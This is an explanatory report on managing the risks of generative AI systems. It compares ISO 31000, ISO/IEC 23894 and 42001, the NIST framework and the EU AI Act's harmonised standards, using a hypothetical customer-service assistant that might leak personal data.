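# Risk management for generative AI systems: continuous assessment and international standards

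## What risk management means for a generative AI system

Risk management is how an organisation finds out what could go wrong, judges how much it matters, and reduces the risk to a level it has decided to accept. The aviation, nuclear power and medical device industries have done this for decades. Developers of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code, started more recently. They borrow much of their method from international standards, documents in which experts from many countries agree on how to do a job. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of the relevant standards, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

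ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is the general standard. Its sixteen pages of advice apply to any organisation and any kind of risk, but ISO rules out using it for certification. The AI-specific guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, has the same structure, so a reader who knows the ISO 31000 cycle can follow most of the later documents.

### The system and the firms around it

A model is one part of an AI system, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The model is the trained part, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A large language model does this with text. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) that such a model cannot do anything for a customer until someone puts software around it. A system may also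 contain several models. In the EDPS's example of a voice translator, one model turns speech into text, another translates the text, and a third turns the translation back into speech.

A generative AI system has one or more models, an application that sends them messages and returns their replies, and often some tools, which are functions the models can call, such as a database search. It also has users, whose behaviour is not part of the design. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment to the two bodies' AI vocabulary, defines the term broadly as any AI system whose techniques and models "aim to generate new content".

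Two roles recur in the standards and in EU law. The developer, which EU texts call the provider, builds or adapts a model or system and offers it to others. The deployer uses the system in its own work or services. Someone who only chats with the system in private life is neither a developer nor a deployer.

In a hypothetical example, a developer adapts a language model into a customer-service assistant that reads customer records to answer questions and handles 2 million conversations a month. A business that offers the assistant to its own customers is a deployer. Many things could go wrong, but one harm is enough to illustrate risk management: the assistant gives one customer's personal data to someone else.

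That could happen because of how this invented assistant works. Before the model writes a reply, the application fetches text from the records and adds it to the model's input, along with the developer's instructions and the customer's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. ISO/IEC note in the draft vocabulary that it helps to mitigate hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. But it also puts a real person's details into the input, and anything in the input can appear in the reply. Retrieval is therefore a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm.

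### The ISO 31000 cycle

The cycle starts with scope and context. Before looking for risks, the organisation defines what the system is for, what it includes, and which people it may affect. For the invented assistant, someone has to decide whether "the system" includes the deployer's customer database. If it does not, nobody may assess the risk of a database error that leads to a leak.

At the same stage, the organisation sets its risk criteria, the rules for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Setting them early matters because a team that has finished the product and seen its estimated risk will be tempted to set the acceptable limit just above that estimate.

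The first of the three steps in risk assessment is identification. ISO describes a risk in terms of its source, an event, the event's consequences, and existing controls. In the invented case, the source is the record text in the model's input, the event is a reply that contains another customer's address, and the consequ
ence depends on who reads the reply and what they do next. This step produces a risk register, a list of risks for use in the later steps.

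The next step is analysis, in which the organisation works out how likely each event is and how bad its consequences would be. ISO 31000 allows likelihood to be expressed in words or numbers. Many organisations use grades, and the EDPS prints a typical grid of likelihood against severity beside the formula "Risk = Likelihood x Impact". The grid departs from the formula by rating the most severe harm "Very high" even when the event is unlikely. Scoring both scales from one to four and multiplying would not give that result. The grid therefore includes a value judgement that a bad enough outcome should not get a low grade merely because it is rare.

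Evaluation compares the result with the criteria and ends in a decision. The organisation can avoid the risk by dropping the activity, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. ISO texts use the terms risk treatment or risk control; mitigation is the plainer word for any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The organisation then checks the remaining, or residual, risk and repeats the process if it is still too high. This process does not have to end in approval. The EDPS tells EU institutions that they may find no reasonable way to mitigate the risks of a planned system, and must then look for a different solution.

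Throughout these steps, the organisation also consults the people who know about the risk or would bear it, records what it decided and why, and monitors whether its assessment still holds. Monitoring is necessary because, as ISO notes under its definition of a control, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". For example, a filter that should catch leaked addresses may miss some. ISO also lists "dynamic" among its principles of risk management, because risks appear, change and vanish as circumstances change. The EU's AI Act makes this a duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9, which Spain's AI supervisory agency reproduces in a guide for companies (AESIA (2025)), requires a "continuous iterative process" through the system's entire life. In practice, this means continuous assessment, in which the developer repeats the assessment on a schedule,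 on set triggers and when monitoring data show a need for it.

ISO 31000 treats identification and analysis as separate steps, while product-safety standards include identification in "risk analysis". Two companies that both report finishing their risk analysis may therefore have done different amounts of work.

### Two meanings of "risk"

A company can follow every step of the risk management cycle without specifying what it counts as a risk. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and adds that an effect can be positive, negative or both. The objectives are those of the organisation.

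Product-safety standards focus on the people who might get hurt. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), a guide for committees on including safety in their standards, defines risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Its definition of harm covers injuries, ill health, and damage to property or the environment, but does not mention privacy. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), a European standard being written to support the AI Act, also defines risk by probability and severity but includes a wider range of harm. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope clause excludes the management of "risk faced by organizations".

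Suppose that the invented assistant gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, and nobody ever reports it to the company. If the company applies ISO 31000 to its commercial objectives, the disclosure has almost no effect on them, because it leads to no fine, lost contract or bad press. ISO 31000's definition of risk includes good effects as well as bad ones, so the company also counts the wages that the assistant saves, which may well outweigh the expected cost of leaks. Under Guide 51, the company leaves out the wages and assesses how likely the former partner is to turn up at the customer's door and how badly that could end. If the former partner never comes, nobody is injured and no property is damaged, so under Guide 51 there was a danger but no harm. Under the European draft, the disclosure can count in itself, as an interference with the customer's right to privacy.

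Conversely, a rude or ridiculous reply that spreads on social media could do the company considerable harm without harming any customer.

The choice also affects which responses are useful. AESIA gives an insurance policy as an example of transferring a risk, but the customer's address is still exposed after the insurer pays the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) does not count transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces the harm.

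The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) sees "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals, and its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* asks standards writers to put individuals first. The EDPS combines the two by keeping the ISO 31000 process and stipulating that the objective is to protect people's fundamental rights, so that a threat to those rights becomes a risk in ISO's sense. Nothing in ISO 31000 forbids this, but it is easier for a supervisor to stipulate than for a company to follow, because the company also has objectives such as sales targets, and some of them will conflict with protecting rights. Ziosi and colleagues take the structure of the process from ISO 31000 and give Guide 51 priority on content. That seems the sounder arrangement for a developer whose product can hurt people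 outside the firm, with the firm's own losses assessed separately.

### Where generative AI strains the cycle

The risk management cycle works best on a product that someone can describe fully in advance. The JRC wrote in 2024 that existing international standards did not address many modern AI systems, including those based on generative AI. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that AI-specific standards still mainly suit narrow systems, which are built for one task. Their paper reviews the literature on frontier AI, their term for general-purpose systems, and lists unsettled questions; it does not measure how often risk management fails. Even a customer-service assistant has most of the same difficulties if it is built on a general-purpose model.

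Open-ended use is the most obvious of them. Customers can type anything into a chat window, so they will ask the invented assistant for legal advice, jokes, and a neighbour's order history. Safety standards require a developer to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose, and CEN-CENELEC extend that phrase to misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

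The outputs also vary. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The same question can therefore get a harmless reply one time and a reply that leaks information the next, with no change to the system in between. A tester who asks once and sees a good answer has seen only one possible reply. At 2 million conversations a month, the invented assistant may regularly produce a reply too rare for any tester to have seen.

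No one lists everything a language model will be able to do before it is trained. Its developers discover some abilities afterwards, through testing and sometimes by accident, whereas an engineer specifies the load a lift must carry before building it. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, a model's abilities also depend on the context, the prompting, the tools and the other systems it interacts with. A model with no access to customer records cannot disclose a current one, but it can if it is connected to a record search, even though the model itself has not changed. The developer therefore assesses a particular combination of parts, and the findings may no longer hold if any part changes.

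Such changes are frequent. The developer may swap in a newer model, reword the instructions or add a tool, and each change alters the system that was last assessed. Frequent changes also make planning harder. Standards commonly call for setting scope and objectives early, but also recommend revising them through feedback. Ziosi and colleagues ask when the developer of a system that keeps changing can be confident of knowing enough to set objectives. They leave the question open, and it does not seem to have a general answer. In practice, a developer has to set provisional objectives and decide in advance what would make it reconsider them.

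The last strain comes from the number of organisations involved. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, an organisation has to determine its role in relation to the AI system. With general-purpose models the roles blur, because some firms both make models and sell services built on them, and because customers retrain models for their own purposes. CEN-CENELEC note in their definition of "provider" that a deployer can itself count as one in certain circumstances. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies setting the scope of an assessment have no standardised way to list a system's dependencies or who is responsible where they connect, and they expect blind spots at those points. In the customer-service case, one firm may have trained the model, while the developer wrote the code that fetches the records and the deployer keeps the records. If the assistant reads out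 the wrong address, the cause could be the model's handling of its input, a bug in the lookup code, or a clerk's having merged two customers into one file, and none of the three firms can see all of that on its own.

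## Which standards exist and what force each has

The documents used to manage AI risk differ in force and scope. Some only give advice. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, so an outside auditor can check whether a firm meets them. Some European standards written for the AI Act also bring a legal benefit to firms that follow them. Some documents cover an organisation's policies, roles, processes and records, while others cover a single AI system. A firm can therefore hold a valid certificate that gives a customer little information about the product on sale.

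### Guidance

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, is advice for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI policies, describes how the standard adds sub-clauses to the ISO 31000 structure where AI needs separate treatment. Two annexes list common AI-related objectives and sources of risk, and a third matches the steps of risk management to the stages of an AI system's life. The developer of the invented customer-service assistant could check its own risk register against the list of risk sources. The standard also keeps ISO 31000's stated purpose for risk management, "the creation and protection of value".

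ISO's drafters use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. Guidance contains only recommendations, so an auditor cannot find a firm in breach of it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, also as voluntary guidance. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk management it needs. Under Map, it writes down what a system is for, who will use it and how it could affect people. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the decisions that follow, including whether to proceed with development or deployment. Most of this matches the ISO 31000 cycle, in a different order.

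Since many firms use both families of documents, NIST has also published a crosswalk, a table that matches each item of its framework to the related parts of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, the crosswalk matches一 item under Measure, examining and documenting a system's privacy risk, to the ISO entries on impact assessment, on acquiring and using development data, and on consistency with the organisation's other policies. If the invented developer has already studied how its assistant might leak an address, it can see where that study belongs in an ISO management system.

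However, clauses that the crosswalk lists as related are not necessarily equivalent. Another item under Measure is to demonstrate that a system is safe and that its residual risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. The ISO entries beside it cover event logs, operation and monitoring, verification, and risk assessment. A firm could do all of these and still have a system whose residual risk exceeds its tolerance. The crosswalk also uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and contains slips, such as labelling the same entry "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, so a developer should check it against the published standard.

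Neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor the NIST framework deals specifically with generative AI. NIST later added a generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, and ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 25568. In mid-2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's public release, ISO listed the specification at stage 30.20, which means that the study of a committee draft had begun.

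### Requirements for a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A certification body can audit a firm against it and issue a certificate.

The standard sets requirements for the organisation. An auditor who visits the invented developer would ask whether it has a process for assessing risks such as the disclosure of customer data, whether it follows that process, and whether it corrects failures. The auditor would not check for a maximum number of leaked addresses per million conversations, because the standard leaves such limits to the firm.

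Nor does the certificate have any legal force of its own, though a business customer can make it a condition of a contract.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

The AI Act places most of its demands on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its use, such as hiring or law enforcement, is listed in the Act's Annex III. The Act states in general terms what these systems must achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards, as EU product law has done since 1985.

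A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to one or more of three recognised standards bodies. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21. Experts write a draft, and anyone with an interest can comment during a public enquiry. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and its request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the articles they cover.

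Once a standard is cited, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements in the annex. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. A provider may choose another method, but then it has to make the whole case for conformity itself. The Commission may later restrict or withdraw the citation if a member state or the European Parliament objects to the standard, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

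EN 18286 is the only standard for the AI Act that has taken legal effect so far. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of anyone who provides a high-risk system. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the requirement for quality management, but still has to show by other means that it meets Article 9 on risk management and the articles on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything". Quality management is one of ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards.

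The draft European standard prEN 18228 matters most for risk management, though it leaves out the risks organisations themselves face. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a page from an EU-funded project on standards, says that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two firms with similar hiring tools could therefore both follow it and accept different error rates. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the draft as under development in September 2026. Until the Commission cites a final version, following the draft may be sensible, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

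Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the new text, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, for all of the Act's technical requirements. EN 18286 does not help here because it covers Article 17, which is not one of those requirements. Unless more standards arrive before the duties begin, these manufacturers will need an outside assessment that they could otherwise have avoided.

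### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption

The formal reason is that the Commission has not cited the standard for the AI Act. European bodies can adopt an ISO text in full as a European standard, but adoption alone does not change the burden of proof.

The European Commission also had substantive objections to ISO/IEC 42001. It considered using the standard for Article 17, where it was most likely to fit because both concern how a firm manages itself. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission reported "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and in what the two management systems are meant to achieve. It ruled the standard unsuitable and asked for a new one, which became EN 18286.

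The JRC had given a fuller account in 2024, although it discussed ISO and IEC's AI work in general. Besides its objection that these texts put organisations' aims before individuals, it had others about how the texts work:

- A document that contains only recommendations cannot support a presumption, because there is nothing in it to conform to. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894 whatever its quality.
- Many ISO texts look at the organisation that uses AI. The Act also needs standards that follow a product from the first idea to its use by customers and its later updates.
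- Requirements have to be precise enough to verify. The JRC wanted providers to show that a mitigation works, through tests with suitable metrics and thresholds, and warned that a long list of abstract requirements would do more harm than good.

It accepted some ISO work, saying that an ISO/IEC classification of transparency information could be a solid foundation and that some information security controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family would carry over.

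The strongest objection to ISO/IEC 42001 seems to be the one about aims. EN 18286 is also used to assess organisations, so that cannot be what disqualifies the ISO standard. A firm certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may well have good procedures, and it could include protecting customers in its objectives. But the standard lets it choose other objectives, so a regulator cannot presume that every certified firm has chosen the right ones.

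### The timetable and the Code of Practice

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, they missed that date and then a second one in August 2025. Lawmakers gave the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun. Systems listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

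Lawmakers did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other firms build. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. No harmonised standard exists for these rules, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one.

It points model providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two cover duties that the Act places on providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping documentation and having a copyright policy. The third applies only to the few providers whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and covers assessing and mitigating severe harms.

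Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory can use it to show how it complies. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity. A signatory has an accepted method and common terminology with its supervisor, but still bears the burden of proof.

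| Document | Purpose | What it covers or judges | Status, December 2026 | Legal effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Advice on AI risk management | Organisation's processes | Published 2023 | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Advice in four functions | Organisation and its systems | Published 2023 | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Advice on generative AI risks | Generative AI systems | Committee draft in mid-2026 | None |
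| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Organisation | Published 2023, open to certification | None of its own |
| EN 18286 | Requirements for quality management under the AI Act | Organisation that provides AI systems | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 | Presumption of conformity for Article 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Requirements for risk management under the AI Act | Provider's work on each AI system | Draft | None before citation |
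| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Commitments on the Act's model rules | Model provider and its models | In use since 2025 | A way to show compliance, without presumption |

### Narrow, slow and closed

Ziosi and colleagues' finding that AI-specific standards mainly suit systems built for one task is also relevant to the European programme. The Commission's request leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, but the JRC asked the drafters to cover high-risk systems that contain such a model. A hiring tool built on a large language model therefore falls within the planned standards, while the language model alone does not. This division is reasonable only if the hiring tool's provider can find out what it needs to know about the model. Under the amended Act, the provider and the model's supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier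 will give.

Drafting has been slow for several reasons. Standards bodies work by consensus, and the JRC reported that agreeing on the scope of new texts had tested "the limits of decision-making processes". The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, and found faults in their level of detail, structure and how they fitted together. Drafting from scratch was always likely to take years, and ruling out the existing ISO standard for quality management added to the work.

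The complaint about secrecy is the most developed. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory set it out in *Bias baked in* (2025), which drew on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in the work. The group accused companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and Google of steering the drafts towards permissive rules, and said civil society was outnumbered and short of money. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025) gave the group's figures for JTC 21, where 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, about 55% together.

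The Commission cites a figure that points the other way. In a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could have been made in good faith, because the campaigners categorised people from outside, whereas the questionnaire relied on what experts reported. A consultant might appear as business in one and as independent in the other. The Commission does not say in its reply how many people answered. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the committee's membership list omits employers and its code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliation without consent.

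Headcounts may not be the best measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms and receives EU money, chairs the working group responsible for both the quality management and the risk management texts. Consumer and trade union bodies also take part. But the European Commission concedes that such organisations struggle with the length of the process and the cost of attending. Large companies can more easily pay someone to attend meetings for years.

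Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect before citation. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on those papers. The Commission's reading may be right in law, but under it the public gains its clearest right to see the text only after the drafters have stopped changing it, and has no equivalent right to learn who argued for what.

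The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which summarises the decision of 25 November 2026 on the complaint, reports no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of their texts before approval. She also stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways the Commission could press for more of it. The title of the announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions only that request and could easily be mistaken for a finding against the Commission.

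### Faster procedures and profiles

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays in October 2025. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then did well at the public enquiry, the bodies would publish it without the usual formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

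EN 18286 came out the following July, but the other texts were still under development in October, so the package had sped up the work, but not enough to meet its own target comfortably. It also makes the complaint about openness harder to answer, because a smaller group writes the text and a consumer organisation that spots a fault at the enquiry may have to wait for a second edition to see it corrected. CEN-CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and note that the working groups and the public still see each draft before publication. The trade-off seems defensible for a standard that firms needed two years ago, provided that the second editions follow.

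Profiles avoid the problem of narrow standards by adapting a general framework to one kind of system, without having to revise the framework itself. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written one for general-purpose models. It keeps the structure of the NIST framework, which a firm may already use, and adds practices for developers of large models whose later uses nobody can list in advance. A university team can also revise such a document without waiting for dozens of national committees to agree. However, the profile lacks those committees' consensus and has no legal effect, so it can improve a developer's practices but cannot shift the burden of proof.

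### What different developers would choose

A small firm that builds something like the invented customer-service assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Answering questions about orders is very different from hiring or law enforcement, and the 2026 amendments confirm that AI used only for user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The firm must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, and EU data protection law applies to the records it handles. The NIST framework is a good starting point for the risk work because it is free. ISO/IEC 23894 suits a firm that already follows ISO 31000. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 can wait until business customers ask for it. The firm would not need EN 18286, because it does not have the duty that standard addresses.

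The firm supplying the assistant should state clearly that the product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, a customer that later turns it into a tool for screening job applicants becomes the provider. The original firm would then normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but the clear statement releases it from that obligation.

A company that sells such a screening tool in the EU has the opposite priorities. It should start with EN 18286, the only standard that already gives a presumption of conformity, and use the draft of prEN 18228 to plan its risk management. The draft may change before it is cited, so some work may need redoing, but waiting is riskier because the duties begin in December 2027 and a firm cannot go back to collect evidence from a product's early development. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse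 many of its procedures and records, but it has to check that they address the harm to people that the Act covers. Small companies may use simplified versions of some parts of the quality management system, as long as they have no partner or linked enterprises.

A frontier laboratory, a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose models, cannot obtain a presumption of conformity for those models. The Code of Practice is its most useful choice in the EU, because the rules are already enforceable and the Code covers severe risks that ISO/IEC 42001 does not name. The laboratory would also keep its own safety framework, the published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and could use the Berkeley profile to look for gaps in it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may reassure corporate customers about how the firm runs its business. If the laboratory also sells a hiring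 tool built on its own model, the high-risk rules will apply to that product too, and the Commission's AI Office will supervise it instead of a national authority.

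## Setting up the management system under ISO/IEC 42001

A management system consists of the policies, roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to pursue an aim and check itself. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out the requirements for one in Clauses 4 to 10, and its Annex A lists controls to choose from. The standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", as its introduction states, and refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for how to manage risk. European firms may also come across it as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, because CEN approved the ISO/IEC text without changes in March 2026.

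### The clauses as a sequence of work

A firm can work through the clauses in any order, but the printed order suits a first set-up because most clauses use the results of earlier ones.

Clause 4 covers context and scope. The organisation lists the issues that affect its AI work, such as laws, contracts and competitors, and must decide whether climate change is one of them. It determines its role for each AI system, identifies the interested parties and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. An interested party can be anyone a decision affects, so the fictional developer has to consider the people in its customers' databases as well as the businesses that pay for the assistant. Finally, the organisation sets and records the boundary of the management system.

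Under Clause 5, top management writes an AI policy that must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Very general wording would satisfy this, but a policy is more useful if it helps people make specific decisions. For example, a rule against releasing any system whose residual risk exceeds the firm's criteria helps decide whether to release the assistant, which a promise of "responsible AI" does not. Top management must also make someone responsible for conformity with the standard and for reporting on the management system's performance.

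Planning, in Clause 6, probably takes the most work. The organisation sets its risk criteria and designs processes for assessing risks, mitigating them, and assessing how its AI systems may affect people and society. Repeated risk assessments have to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so the organisation needs to write down its scales and methods. Otherwise, the estimated risk of a leak might fall only because a more optimistic colleague did the second assessment. Designated managers then approve the mitigation plan and accept the residual risk.

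The clause is weak on identifying risks, because the organisation looks for those that help or hinder its own AI objectives. It has to consider the consequences for individuals and societies, as well as for itself, when it analyses those risks. If the invented developer's objectives cover only cost and response times, a leak that nobody reports might never get onto its list of risks. The impact assessment is a partial safeguard, because the organisation has to consider its results in the risk assessment. ISO/IEC also allow an organisation to adopt another definition of risk, such as the one in Guide 51. That definition leaves out privacy, so the developer would do well to make protecting customers' data one of its objectives too.

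Clause 7 covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and document control. Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends adding social scientists and historians to the team that looks for high-impact scenarios, because they may notice risks that arise from how an AI system interacts with other parts of society. The hypothetical developer could start with someone who knows how to test a retrieval system for leaks.

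Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out the processes for risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment that it designed under Clause 6. The organisation has to repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes, so Clause 8 is the standard's main basis for continuous assessment. The firm chooses the intervals and decides what counts as significant. For the invented assistant, a new model is clearly a significant change. Rewording the instructions is harder to classify, and the firm should decide how to treat it before there is pressure to release.

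Clause 9 covers monitoring and measurement, internal audit, and a review in which top management looks at the results and decides what to change. An outside party can carry out the internal audit on the organisation's behalf, which helps a firm so small that everyone in it worked on the product.

Clause 10 covers improvement, including how to respond to a nonconformity, which is a failure to fulfil a requirement. Skipping a release test that the firm's own procedure requires is a nonconformity, even if no data leaks. A leaked address is not necessarily one, because the firm may have accepted that a few leaks would occur. The firm has to deal with a nonconformity and, where needed, take corrective action to remove its cause. If the team skipped the test because it took two days, running it the following week corrects that one failure, while making the test faster or blocking any release without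 a test result addresses the cause.

The clauses follow the plan-do-check-act cycle that ISO/IEC 42001 shares with ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), as Dhiman notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). An organisation plans its work, does it, checks the results and acts on them, which changes the next plan. The table shows one common way to divide the clauses. Clauses 8 and 9 contain the main requirements to repeat work at planned intervals. Most other work is repeated when something changes.

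| Clause | Stage | Main records | When the work repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Context and scope | Plan | Scope of the management system | When the context changes |
| 5. Leadership | Plan | AI policy, assigned roles | When the policy comes up for review |
| 6. Planning | Plan | Risk criteria, assessment and mitigation processes, statement of applicability, mitigation plan, objectives | When risks, mitigations or objectives change |
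| 7. Support | Do | Evidence of competence, controlled documents | As staff and documents change |
| 8. Operation | Do | Results of risk assessments, mitigation and impact assessments | At planned intervals and on significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Measurements, internal audit reports, decisions of the management review | At planned intervals |
| 10. Improvement | Act | Nonconformities, corrective actions and their results | After each nonconformity, with improvement continuing in between |

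### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10. The groups cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Dhiman gives the same count. Other totals circulate, partly because the life-cycle group has two parts with separate objectives, so counting objectives instead of groups can give ten.

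Under Clause 6, a firm first decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs to do so. It then checks its list against the 38 controls in Annex A for omissions, and adds its own controls where the annex lacks what it needs. It does not have to adopt all 38. The order matters because the annex is general, with entries on roles and impact assessment, for example, but none on fetching the wrong customer's record. A developer that starts from the annex and writes a policy for each entry could leave its system unprotected against the leak it most needs to prevent.

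The result is the statement of applicability, a document that lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A firm can leave out a control if the risk assessment shows no need for it, or if no outside requirement calls for it. ISO/IEC's definition of the statement adds that it has to reflect all identified risks and the controls that address them, so each entry needs a link to the risk register. Three entries for the invented assistant might look like this:

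| Control | Decision | Justification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.3.2, roles and responsibilities | Included | A leak could start in the model, the lookup code or the deployer's records, so staff need to know who investigates and who can switch the assistant off | Signed role descriptions, with a deputy for each role |
| A.9.2, processes for responsible use of AI systems | Excluded | The scope covers the assistant as a product for other firms, and the developer does not use it or any other AI system within that scope | Inventory of AI systems, which the developer checks before each management review |
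| The developer's own control: the lookup code returns only the records of the customer who has logged in | Added | The risk register lists disclosure to another customer, and no control in Annex A is specific enough to prevent it | Test results for each release, access logs |

The exclusion is the entry most likely to go wrong, because it depends on the firm's role as developer and stops being valid when the firm's own support staff start using the assistant. The third control could also fail without any change on the developer's side. If a clerk at the deployer has merged two customers into one file, the code will work as designed but disclose another customer's address. The developer needs another control for that case, such as a contractual duty on the deployer to check for merged files.

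### Choosing the scope

The organisation decides whether its management system covers the whole company or a single product. A company-wide system ensures that no product is left out, but it takes longer to build and covers many uses of AI that carry little risk. Starting with one product is quicker. It also changes who counts as top management, because ISO/IEC define the term as the people who run the part of the organisation that the system covers. The head of the customer-service product could then write the AI policy and accept the product's residual risk, even though their bonus depends on that product.

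The invented developer can reasonably limit the scope to the assistant if it includes everything the firm controls that could cause a leak: the lookup code, the instructions, the filters, and the way the firm chooses and updates the model. A developer that trains or retrains its own model should also include that work and its training data. Otherwise, the management system would not cover many of the decisions that shape the assistant's behaviour.

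### Extending an existing system

Many software firms already have an information security management system under ISO/IEC 27001. That standard shares its clause numbers and much of its text with ISO/IEC 42001, so these firms can extend their existing document control, internal audits and management reviews to AI.

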